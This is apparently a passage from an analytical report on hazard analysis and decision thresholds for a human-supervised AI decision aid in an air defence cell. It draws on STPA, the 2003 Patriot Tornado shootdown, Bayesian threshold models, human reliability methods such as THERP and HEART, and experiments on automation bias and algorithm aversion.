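Explaining an error like this is harder if the aid uses machine learning to assign labels, because the analyst may have no readable rule to inspect. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three civilian uses of AI: predicting sepsis in premature babies, dosing insulin and generating images for storyboards. They found that the method's steps still apply but need adapting to opaque models with uncertain capabilities. The sepsis tool is the most similar to a battle management aid, because it warns a clinician, who then decides what to do.

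*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can be both a controller and controlled. The aid in the cell is both, because it commands the launcher and the operator controls it. The paper provides prompts for finding AI-related causes, but leaves hybrid controllers made up of people and AI to later work.

### The 2006 missile defence assessment

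*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STPA to assess the American Ballistic Missile Defense System. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard worked for a safety engineering company. The agency was joining radars, Aegis ships and ground-based interceptors that separate programmes had developed. Each programme had examined the safety of its own part, but the agency needed to know what risks remained once the parts worked together.

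Interface specifications and user manuals can help analysts identify the commands and feedback. For each command, the team filled in a worksheet on what would happen if somebody omitted it, gave it wrongly, mistimed it or stopped it too soon. They then checked requirements, designs and test records to see whether the real system allowed the problem and whether anything guarded against it.

The paper illustrates this with a fictional interceptor system and a single hazard, an inadvertent launch. The "fire enable" command makes a launch station accept firing orders. Leaving it out can't cause an inadvertent launch, and giving it late only delays one. Giving it wrongly or too early brings the station a step closer to launching. If it arrives out of sequence with "fire disable", the station could stay ready to fire when nobody intends it to. The command can't be stopped too soon because it is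 a single message.

The worksheet gives two ways in which the system could send "fire enable" wrongly:

- The software sends the command when an operator enters "weapons free" and at least one track is active. Operators choose when a track stops being active, for instance after a confirmed intercept. If they switch off all these options, old tracks stay active for ever, and an accidental "weapons free" enables firing even with no threat in the sky.
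- Crews test the system with a simulated interceptor. When a launch station switches from the simulator to live interceptors, the fire control computer finds out slightly late. In that gap, it could send a test command to a station with live weapons.

Neither involves a broken component. Interviews with the developers helped reveal the problem with old tracks. The analysts used the worksheet to work out what to ask about, but they still needed people who knew the software.

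Pereira and colleagues report that the assessment gave managers a sound basis for accepting risks and planning remedies. They publish no findings about the real system, so outsiders can't check how much the method uncovered.

Their example also shows how the choice of hazards can hide a rejection. They dismiss a missing "fire enable" as at most a "mission assurance concern", because inadvertent launch is the only hazard under study. For the same reason, the analysis would omit an operator's refusal to fire at a real missile. If they had included a hazard like H-1, the missing command would have been one of the most important entries.

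### McCarthy's study of a Patriot shootdown

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, McCarthy (2013) analysed the accident with CAST, the counterpart to STPA for accidents that have already happened.

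As the Tornado descended to land, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they took to be self-defence. McCarthy worked upwards from the battery and the aircraft to the joint headquarters, looking at each level for missing controls and mistaken beliefs:

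| Level | Inadequate control | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | Broad criteria for recognising missiles, missing codes for one identification mode, no data link | That the target was a missile, and that the remaining identification mode was enough |
| Tornado crew | Probable power failure in the identification system, with no cockpit warning | That the system was working |
| Battalion headquarters | Let the battery operate without other ways to identify aircraft, gave too little training | Possibly that the battery could still recognise friendly aircraft |
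| RAF air wing | Tested only one identification mode before take-off | That the test was enough, and that the crew would get a warning of any later fault |
| Land command | Did not give missile units a complete air picture | None listed |
| Air command | Set approach procedures without allowing for the Patriot batteries | None listed |
| Joint headquarters | Incomplete policies on identification checks and on aircraft near missile units | That the check on the ground was enough |

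The battery had no data link because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Its crew could talk to their battalion only through a neighbouring battery, and that was too slow for a decision like this one. Commanders let the battery operate anyway because it was protecting troops from missiles. In the terms of the invented cell, they lowered the risk of L-1 and raised the risk of L-2.

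McCarthy recommended narrower criteria for recognising missiles, independent checks of identification codes, repeated queries in flight and a review of when a battery may operate without outside information. The Patriot crew's training had taught them to trust the software, and McCarthy recommended that crews also learn to identify targets for themselves and override the software when it is wrong.

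McCarthy's thesis relies on official British and American reports, and some of its recommendations match those of the British inquiry. It mainly adds an account of how each level of command left the level below with too little information, which makes it harder to blame the accident on the people who fired.

All three of McCarthy's hazards concern friendly fire. One is the presence of a friendly aircraft within range, which McCarthy concedes nobody can eliminate without giving up the mission. It would not count as a hazard under the handbook's later rules, which require a hazard to be a state that designers want to prevent. None of the three covers an enemy missile that gets through. McCarthy therefore doesn't consider what would happen if a crew with the recommended training overrode a correct warning about a real anti-radiation missile.

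### Pairing the operator's decisions with the machine's

A Patriot crew and its software must each interpret the same object, often at very different speeds. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, examine the points where a person and a machine exchange information. They adopt an earlier model in which each observes, orients, decides and acts in a loop. The analyst draws the two loops side by side, marks every point where one passes something to the other, and asks what could go wrong there.

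One set of questions is about the machine. How often is its output acceptable, and do its errors follow a pattern? Does it give the same answer to the same input? Is its answer stable when the input changes slightly? Does it report a confidence level, and can it handle inputs at the edge of what its designers planned for? In the invented cell, an aid that switched between "fire" and "hold" whenever a track's speed changed slightly would fail the stability test.

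Larwood and colleagues analyse the human side by asking whether the person intends to use the output as the designer meant. They classify the answer as use, misuse, abuse or disuse. The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues promise an example from command and control in their abstract, but their worked example is a fictional air traffic control system. It is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to get an aircraft with a fuel emergency onto the ground sooner. In the example, software recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the sequence, and the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the software without trying to understand it (disuse) or follow its recommendations without understanding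 them (misuse). Larwood and colleagues trace the confusing output to unusual data and a sequence that keeps changing.

Unclear recommendations here would lead one operator to reject too many of them (disuse) and another to reject too few (misuse). Both operators would need clearer recommendations, but counting rejections wouldn't reveal that.

The example gives less detail on how the person responds. The published extract from the failure table fills in only failures that run from the machine to the human. The row for the opposite direction, where a rejection would belong, is blank. Larwood and colleagues also give no example of abuse, the category an insider would most naturally fall under, and leave a set of security questions for later. They do suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which might help to detect both insiders and operators who have lost trust in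 the aid.

### Adding deliberate acts with STPA-Sec

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to security. STPA-Sec focuses on the system structure that allowed the vulnerability, whereas security analysts often start with the attacker. Leveson (2020) went further and proposed a single definition to cover both safety and security.

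An interceptor flying at an airliner is a hazard whether the cause is a software error or sabotage, so the analyst can keep the same hazards, control structure and table of unsafe control actions when considering sabotage. The loss scenarios need additional work. According to Leveson and Thomas, the analyst has to ask whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw in a decision rule, and whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read the commands and feedback.

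An insider could deliberately cause either scenario from the invented cell. Someone at headquarters could withhold the report that the jet had landed elsewhere, or a technician could disable the repeat query for tracks that have crossed. An analyst who adds landing reports or repeat queries to the design therefore also has to consider who could block them. Finding all the points at which an insider could interfere requires a separate model of the insider.

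An operator who deliberately blocks a sound engagement is harder to fit into this analysis, because the operator has received the right feedback and understands the situation correctly. The flaw is in the decision rule, since the operator wants the missile to get through. The unsafe control action is the same as for an honest mistake, so the analyst can record it without guessing at motives. The remedies differ, though, because better information helps an honest operator decide correctly but could help a saboteur choose a moment when a refusal looks reasonable.

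The worst-case approach suits this kind of adversary. If an insider can wait until a track is ambiguous and the supervisor is distracted, an estimate that assumes the two coincide only by chance will be too low.

### Does STPA find more than a fault tree?

In the handbook, Leveson writes that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees and other older methods. She reports that in all of them, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. In some cases, the analysts didn't know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. She adds that STPA took much less time and money.

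Leveson invented the method, and for some of these comparisons she refers readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops. The military examples also come from people with ties to the method. Leveson supervised McCarthy's thesis and wrote the STPA-Sec paper with Young, and Pereira and colleagues were explaining a method they had chosen and used. These ties are a reason to look for comparisons by people with no stake in the result, though they don't make the claim false.

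The claim is plausible for the kind of system discussed here. The 2021 missile defence tree left out the case where the crew accepts a wrong recommendation, which an analyst who fills in the row "given wrongly" can hardly miss. Pereira and colleagues similarly write that fault tree analysis does not help the analyst decide which events to include, so the result depends on the analyst's experience. Their worksheets give the team prompts, and the work is complete once the team has examined every command.

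But a fault tree can include the same event once somebody has thought of it, so much of STPA's advantage here is that it prompts the analyst to think of such events. A longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily more useful, particularly if many of them hardly ever happen.

STPA also depends on the analyst more than its tables suggest. The four types of unsafe control action may be complete, but the hazards, contexts and scenarios are not, and several of the handbook's lists of causes end in "Etc." Pereira's example and McCarthy's thesis both omit the failure to intercept an incoming missile, because the analysts chose only hazards involving unwanted shots.

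The method's other weakness is that it produces no probabilities. Leveson defends this by arguing that fault trees need failures to be random, and that software and people don't fail at random. She also argues that experts are bad at judging how likely rare events are. The handbook mentions an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

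These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for human error, including the invented 10% in the cell's fault tree. But a commander still has to decide how readily operators should approve recommendations, and that decision depends on the error rate. STPA lists both rejecting a sound recommendation and approving a wrong one, but it doesn't show which is more common, so it isn't enough to make that decision.

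Analysts can use STPA to find the events and other techniques to estimate how often they occur. *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework* contrasts STPA with human reliability analysis, which estimates the likelihood of slips and mistakes but rarely connects them to hazards in the wider system. For the invented cell, an analyst could take the first two rows of the table and estimate how often each event occurs and how many people it would kill. These estimates would be rough, but without them nobody can say whether the operator should be quicker to approve or to reject.

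## Working out when rejecting a recommendation is the greater danger

The operator in the invented air defence cell should approve a recommendation to fire if holding fire is more dangerous. Which choice is more dangerous depends on how likely the track is to be hostile and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The engagement threshold

Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, C_wrong the cost of a wrong engagement and C_miss the cost of a missed threat. Firing is a mistake only if the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Holding fire is a mistake only if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is therefore better when

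p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

or, rearranged,

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the engagement threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if shooting down a friendly jet is nine times as bad as letting a missile through, and falls to 10% if letting the missile through is nine times as bad.

Medical researchers have known the same rule for decades as a way to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer and gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting C_miss for B and C_wrong for H gives the formula above.

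The simple version assumes that interceptors always hit. Suppose instead that they hit 90% of airliners but only 60% of missiles. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%, because at even odds firing is more likely to shoot down an airliner than to stop a missile.

### How often a recommendation is right

Suppose the aid recommends firing at ("flags") 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of harmless ones. On a quiet day, 10 of every 1,000 tracks are hostile. The aid flags an average of 9.5 of them and 19.8 of the 990 harmless ones, so 32% of its flags are right. In a raid, 500 of every 1,000 tracks are hostile. The aid then flags an average of 475 hostile tracks and 10 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags are right.

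This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. A flag is 47.5 times as likely for a hostile track as for a harmless one (95% divided by 2%), so it multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by 47.5. On the quiet day the odds go from 1:99 to about 1:2, and in the raid they go from 1:1 to 47.5:1. If wrongly approving a flag is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the operator should approve an unchecked flag in the raid but not on the quiet day.

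*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, applies this reasoning to air defence. Its example combines four invented sources: a friend-or-foe query, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, a visual sighting and reports from a data network. If 90% of aircraft are friendly and shooting at a friend carries a heavy penalty, the rule with the lowest expected penalty declares an aircraft hostile only when the evidence is at least 81 times as likely to come from an enemy aircraft as from a friendly one. Only 13% of enemy aircraft produce evidence that strong. If 99% of aircraft are friendly, the threshold rises to 891, and the rule never declares an aircraft hostile because even the strongest combination of evidence reaches only 270.

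Konaev, Huang and Chahal write in *Trusted Partners* (2021) that the right amount of trust in a machine depends on both its capabilities and the context of the task. In the cell, the aid is equally capable on both days, but the chance that its advice is wrong falls from 68% to 2%.

### The value of an independent check

Now suppose the operator checks each flag against other information. The check wrongly clears 10% of hostile tracks and rightly clears 90% of harmless ones. This operator is more careful than the one in the fault tree, who approved 30% of wrong recommendations. For now, assume that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's and that the check always finishes in time.

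| Per 1,000 tracks | Quiet day | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks flagged | 9.5 | 475 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 19.8 | 10 |
| Wrong engagements the check prevents | 17.8 | 9 |
| True engagements the check loses | 0.95 | 47.5 |
| Chance a flagged track is hostile if the operator confirms it | 81% | 99.8% |
| Chance a flagged track is hostile if the operator clears it | 5% | 84% |

On the quiet day, the check prevents about 18 wrong engagements and blocks about one correct one. In the raid, it prevents 9 wrong engagements and blocks about 48 correct ones. This is because a flagged track that the operator believes to be harmless is still hostile 84% of the time in a raid (last row), since the operator's evidence is weaker than the combined evidence of the flag and the raid.

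*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses the term "broken leg" for the relatively uncommon cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. The friendly jet with the broken transponder is one such case. These cases make the check worthwhile, but in a raid the operator's own mistakes greatly outnumber them.

Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to further tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A test is worth doing only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the numbers above mean that checking a flag makes sense when between about 0.2% and 16% of tracks are hostile. Above 16%, a check achieves nothing because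 the operator should approve flags even after a check has cleared them.

The operator may not know whether a raid has begun, especially in the first minute of a surprise attack. If there is a 10% chance that one has, any given track has a 5.9% chance of being hostile. An AI flag raises that to 75%, and the operator's check then raises it to 96% if it supports the flag or lowers it to 25% if it doesn't. The operator should still follow the check.

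### When the operator and the aid share a faulty sensor

The operator's check is worth much less if it relies on the same evidence as the aid. Suppose a radar fault makes a descending airliner look like a diving missile. The aid flags the airliner, and the operator reads the same false altitude and confirms the flag.

In the extreme case, the operator makes every mistake that the aid makes. The operator then approves every wrong flag, so any flag the operator rejects must be correct. The operator's check prevents no wrong engagements, but it can still block correct ones. In the raid, if the operator still misjudges 50 of the 500 hostile tracks, 25 of them are tracks the aid also missed. The other 25 are threats that the aid flagged correctly and the operator rejected.

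For cases in between, analysts can use THERP, a method for estimating human error in nuclear power plants. THERP was designed for two successive human actions, so applying it to an aid and an operator is an approximation. It raises the probability of the second error by a fraction of the gap between that probability and 100%. The fraction is 5% if the second action depends little on the first, one seventh if the dependence is moderate, and half if it is high.

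| Dependence | Operator approves a wrong flag | Wrong engagements prevented, quiet day | Wrong engagements prevented, raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| Low | 14.5% | 16.9 | 8.6 |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| High | 55% | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Complete | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The evidence for the fractions is weak. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's developers never documented a basis for them. Yang and Park's estimates, from students running a nuclear plant simulator, range from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, but each is based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed. They found weaker dependence between actions in different areas of the interface, which is a modest reason to give the cell's operator a source of information outside the aid's display.

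It is also a mistake to treat agreement between two judgments as confirmation when both rest on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. In their medical example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent ones mean 83.1%. But if both results come from the same X-ray, the second adds almost no information.

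The cell's supervisor could easily make this mistake on the quiet day. If the aid and the operator agree that a track is hostile, the supervisor may assume an 81% chance that it is and let the launch go ahead. If the operator only repeated what the aid's display showed, the true chance is 32%, and the supervisor should stop the launch if wrongly launching and wrongly holding fire are equally bad.

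Buying a better aid may not solve this. In the model by Amin and colleagues, the overlap (the share of the AI's information that the person already has) stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same pool of sources. A new sensor could change the overlap. In Ralston's example, adding three mediocre but independent sources cut the share of friendly aircraft declared hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, while half of the enemy aircraft were still declared hostile.

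People who haven't seen an AI's answer may still make errors on the same cases as the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used existing judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks ties. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person also disagreed with it only 47% of the time. A likely reason is that some cases are misleading for everyone.

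In all 10 datasets, the procedure was still more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. The tie-breaker was also needed in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be difficult in 40 seconds.

### Delay as a rejection

An operator who is still checking when the 40 seconds run out has rejected the recommendation, even if about to approve it.

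Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022), in *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, use a simple model of this problem in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Their workers have 60 seconds to escape a toxic gas leak. The chance of running out of time, Pt, is the chance that the time a worker needs exceeds the time available. They combine it with Pc, the chance of a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting:

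total chance of failure = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

Pt rises from 0.3% to 26.6% if the average escape time increases from 31 seconds (standard deviation 10.5) to 50 seconds (standard deviation 16).

Suppose the length of the operator's check is normally distributed, with a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 8 seconds. The check overruns the 40 seconds 10.6% of the time. Since the operator also wrongly clears 10% of hostile tracks, the chance of losing a correctly flagged threat is 1 − (0.90 × 0.894), or 19.5%.

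The table compares four policies per 1,000 tracks. It leaves out threats the aid never flags, which are the same under every policy.

| Policy | Quiet day: wrong engagements | Quiet day: threats lost | Raid: wrong engagements | Raid: threats lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every flag at once | 19.8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Check, with unlimited time | 2.0 | 0.95 | 1 | 47.5 |
| Check, with 40 seconds | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 92.6 |
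| Reject every flag | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 475 |

If the mistakes are equally bad, checking is clearly the best policy on the quiet day, even with the time limit. In the raid, the time limit nearly doubles the threats lost and prevents almost no additional wrong engagements.

The raid figures are probably too optimistic, because they give the operator 40 seconds for each track. If two flags appear together and the operator checks them one after the other, the second check finishes after 60 seconds on average and misses the deadline 96% of the time.

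A slow aid causes delays too. According to NRC guidance on linked failures, one failure can change the time required or available for the next action. If the aid's recommendation arrives 5 seconds late, the operator's chance of running out of time rises from 10.6% to 26.6%. If it arrives 10 seconds late, the chance rises to 50%. A fault tree that treats a late aid and a slow operator as independent events leaves out this effect.

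The model needs realistic times. Franklin and colleagues estimated theirs by judgment, and for an outdoor leak their three separate estimates of Pt ranged from 4% to 84%. Timing an exercise with a stopwatch would give the cell better numbers. The analyst should also check whether slow decisions tend to concern ambiguous tracks, since the calculation above assumes that they don't.

If the aid fired unless the operator objected, an overrun would instead count as approval. On the quiet day, the 10.6% chance of an overrun would then raise the number of wrong engagements from 2.0 to 3.9.

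### Why a count of rejections misleads

If we ignore delays and again assume independent errors, the operator rejects 18.8 of 29.3 recommendations (64%) on the quiet day, and 95% of those rejections are right. In the raid, the operator rejects 56.5 of 485 recommendations (12%), and 84% of those rejections are wrong. An analysis that treats every rejection as a failure would therefore misclassify 95% of rejections on the quiet day and 16% in the raid.

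The operator applies the same check on both days, but anyone who looked only at the rejection rate would conclude that the operator was disloyal or distrustful on the quiet day and had improved by the time of the raid.

The analyst should therefore separate rejections by what the track actually was. Rejections of hostile tracks belong in the fault tree for a missile that gets through. In the fault tree for shooting down a friendly jet, the analyst should use the share of wrong recommendations that the operator approves. Cruz and colleagues' concern E-7, "not following command recommendation", doesn't make this distinction, so an analyst who used it to count failures would include rejections that saved aircraft.

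The mistake also affects the choice of remedy. Suppose training makes the operator half as likely to reject any flag. In the raid, the operator would engage about 24 more real threats but also make 4.5 more wrong engagements. On the quiet day, the operator would engage 0.5 more real threats and make about nine more wrong engagements.

Penalties for rejecting recommendations can have a similar effect. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows an AI's advice whenever their own confidence is below a cutoff. If the employer cares only about accuracy, the best cutoff is the AI's own accuracy. Rewarding reliance on the AI raises the cutoff, so the worker follows advice that is less reliable than their own judgment. A commander who records every rejection as a failure gives operators a similar incentive.

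Even without such incentives, operators may not adjust enough between a quiet day and a raid. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers identified simulated people using an aid that was sometimes more likely to detect hostile targets and sometimes more likely to detect friendly ones. The soldiers changed how readily they called a target hostile, but not by enough.

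### Can the costs of lives form a ratio?

One objection to the threshold is that nobody can say how many missed missiles are as bad as one destroyed airliner. Ralston accepts that this comparison is a subjective judgment for commanders to make. Kim (2008), in *Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques*, calls weighting errors by their harm "very subjective" and prefers to maximise accuracy.

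But maximising accuracy also sets a ratio, of one to one, because it treats both mistakes as equally bad. On the quiet day, a cell that never fired would be correct on 99% of tracks and one that approved every flag on 98%, so that standard would favour never firing, even though it leaves the airfield undefended.

Any firing policy similarly implies a range of ratios, even if the commander never states one. An operator who approves unchecked flags on the quiet day acts as if a missed threat were at least 2.1 times as bad as a wrong engagement.

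A rough ratio is often enough. On the quiet day, following the operator's check is the best policy if a missed threat is anywhere from about a quarter as bad as a wrong engagement to 19 times as bad. In the raid, a commander only has to decide whether a wrong engagement is more than 5.3 times as bad as a missed threat. If it isn't, the cell should fire at every flagged track.

We can draw some conclusions without knowing the ratio. Suppose a standing order allows the cell to fire only if the operator confirms the flag. On the quiet day, a confirmed track is hostile 81% of the time, so firing on it makes sense only if the threshold is below 81%. In the raid, a track the operator has cleared is hostile 84% of the time, so holding fire makes sense only if the threshold is above 84%. No single threshold satisfies both conditions, so the order can be right on both days only if the harms from wrongly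 firing and wrongly holding fire change between them.

A harder version of the objection is that killing people by mistake is morally different from failing to stop an enemy who kills them. The formula can partly account for this. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it. If a commander likewise gives deaths from the cell's own interceptors three times the weight of deaths from enemy missiles, and either mistake would kill the same number of people, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

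An absolute ban on killing civilians by mistake can't be expressed as a weight. For people who prefer limits to ratios, Ralston describes instead capping the chance of declaring a friendly aircraft hostile at, for example, 1%. Under such a cap, the system often can't identify a track as either hostile or friendly. A cap of zero would rule out firing whenever hostile and friendly aircraft can produce the same readings.

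The harm from a wrong decision also varies between engagements. A missile heading for an empty hangar threatens less than one heading for a barracks, and mistakenly shooting down a drone is less serious than shooting down an airliner. An operator can't weigh all this in 40 seconds, so the commander has to set thresholds for the main cases in advance and revise them when the threat changes.

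## Estimating how often operators reject or follow advice

The previous section assumed that the operator in the invented cell misjudges 10% of hostile tracks and 10% of harmless ones. An analyst can replace that figure with a rate calculated from published tables of human error, which are quick to use but describe other kinds of work. The analyst can also use rates from experiments in which people received advice from an AI. These experiments are closer to the problem, but their results differ widely.

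### An error rate from HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, is one of the quicker methods of human reliability analysis. The nuclear, rail and healthcare industries have used it since. The analyst picks the closest of nine generic task types, each with a nominal error rate, and multiplies that rate by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) give the largest factor, about 17, to unfamiliar tasks. Time pressure can multiply the error rate by up to 11, and boredom by 1.4.

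These are worst-case values, so the analyst also judges how much of each one applies. If E is the maximum factor and p the proportion that applies, the nominal rate is multiplied by

(E − 1) × p + 1

Suppose the cell's operator has to approve a sound recommendation. HEART's table gives a nominal error rate of 0.02 for a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs relatively little skill. The analyst judges time pressure to be at 20% of its worst case and distraction from radio calls to be at 30%. Bell and Williams added distraction as a condition in their review, with a maximum factor of 4.

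- Time pressure: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3.0
- Distraction: (4 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 = 1.9
- Chance of error: 0.02 × 3.0 × 1.9 = 0.114

The result, 11.4%, is close to the assumed 10%, but another analyst could easily get a different figure because three of the task descriptions in HEART's table arguably fit the operator's job. One of the two alternatives, a "fairly simple task" performed rapidly or with scant attention, has a nominal rate of 0.09 and gives 51%. The other, responding correctly to a system command when an automated system accurately interprets the situation, has a nominal rate of 0.00002 and gives about 0.01%.

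The calculation covers mistakes made in a hurry, but not running out of time. Combining 11.4% with the 10.6% chance of an overrun from the previous section gives a 20.8% chance of losing a correctly flagged threat. An analyst who combines them has to check that the time-pressure factor doesn't already include some of the overruns.

### Why the rate transfers poorly to AI advice

Analysts use HEART to estimate the chance that somebody fails to take an action they already know is correct. But the cell's two fault trees need separate rates for rejecting sound advice and approving wrong advice. HEART's factor of 11 for time pressure doesn't show which of these errors a hurried operator will make. If hurried operators approve whatever the aid recommends, time pressure lowers the rate of rejecting sound advice and raises the rate of approving wrong advice.

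Distrust is also hard to represent in HEART. The closest of its 38 conditions is probably noticeably unreliable instrumentation, which multiplies the estimated error probability by at most 1.6. No condition covers an operator who understands the recommendation and deliberately blocks it.

The evidence behind some factors is thin. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They raised the factor for having more people than a task needs from 1.03 to 1.2 based on one new study, in which learner drivers failed their test more often when another candidate was in the car. They used expert judgement to set the worst case for each condition, and they acknowledge that they are less sure of the size of the effects than of their existence. Williams was reviewing his own method, although separate validation studies found that its results broadly correlate with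 known error rates.

HEART is still useful for comparing two designs of the same console, because a poor choice of nominal rate affects both equally. But estimating the absolute rates requires evidence about people who receive advice.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with the general public, testing 236 cadets in May 2025. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. In the easier rounds, where cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, they switched to a wrong AI answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%). For 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the estimate was 18.2%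 (15.0% to 21.3%).

The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to test how reliance on AI changes with knowledge of it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. The finding for the most experienced group is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. In the comparison with cadets, a person's background in AI didn't predict automation bias, though that analysis tested only for a linear effect.

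People deferred to AI advice far more often in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to recall what the mark was. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

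When a robot disagreed with their identifications, 135 laboratory participants reversed them 58.3% of the time, and 423 online participants did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants still reversed their identifications 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed with them through a text box.

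At the other extreme, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI labels had no detectable effect on the decisions of 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. People and objects were labelled correctly in some clips, wrongly in others and not at all in the rest. A sample this small could miss a modest effect, and a label such as "rifle" is weaker advice than a recommendation to fire.

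A likely reason these results differ is that some participants were better able to judge for themselves. The Australian cadets could see what the stranger was holding, and the West Point cadets had a guide to check against. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer were initially 66% confident, compared with 49% for those who changed it. The operator in the cell can't see the incoming object and knows about it mainly from the aid's display, so the operator's situation is closer to Holbrook's task than to the other two.

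### How often people reject sound advice

Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These figures count every case in which the AI was right and the person didn't switch. The number of trials suggests that this includes people who had agreed with the AI from the start, so it would be a mistake to enter the figures in a fault tree as rejection rates.

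The cadets' rejection rate can be roughly corrected for trials in which they already agreed with the advice. Of their 516 trials, about 258 should have had correct advice, and the cadets didn't switch in 229 of those. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time. If they did as well in the test, they disagreed with correct advice about 59 times and switched in 29 of those cases, so they rejected it about half the time. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. If they were right 85% of the time, the rejection rate would be about a quarter.

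The largest recent experimental study of military personnel also found reluctance to act on information from AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias.

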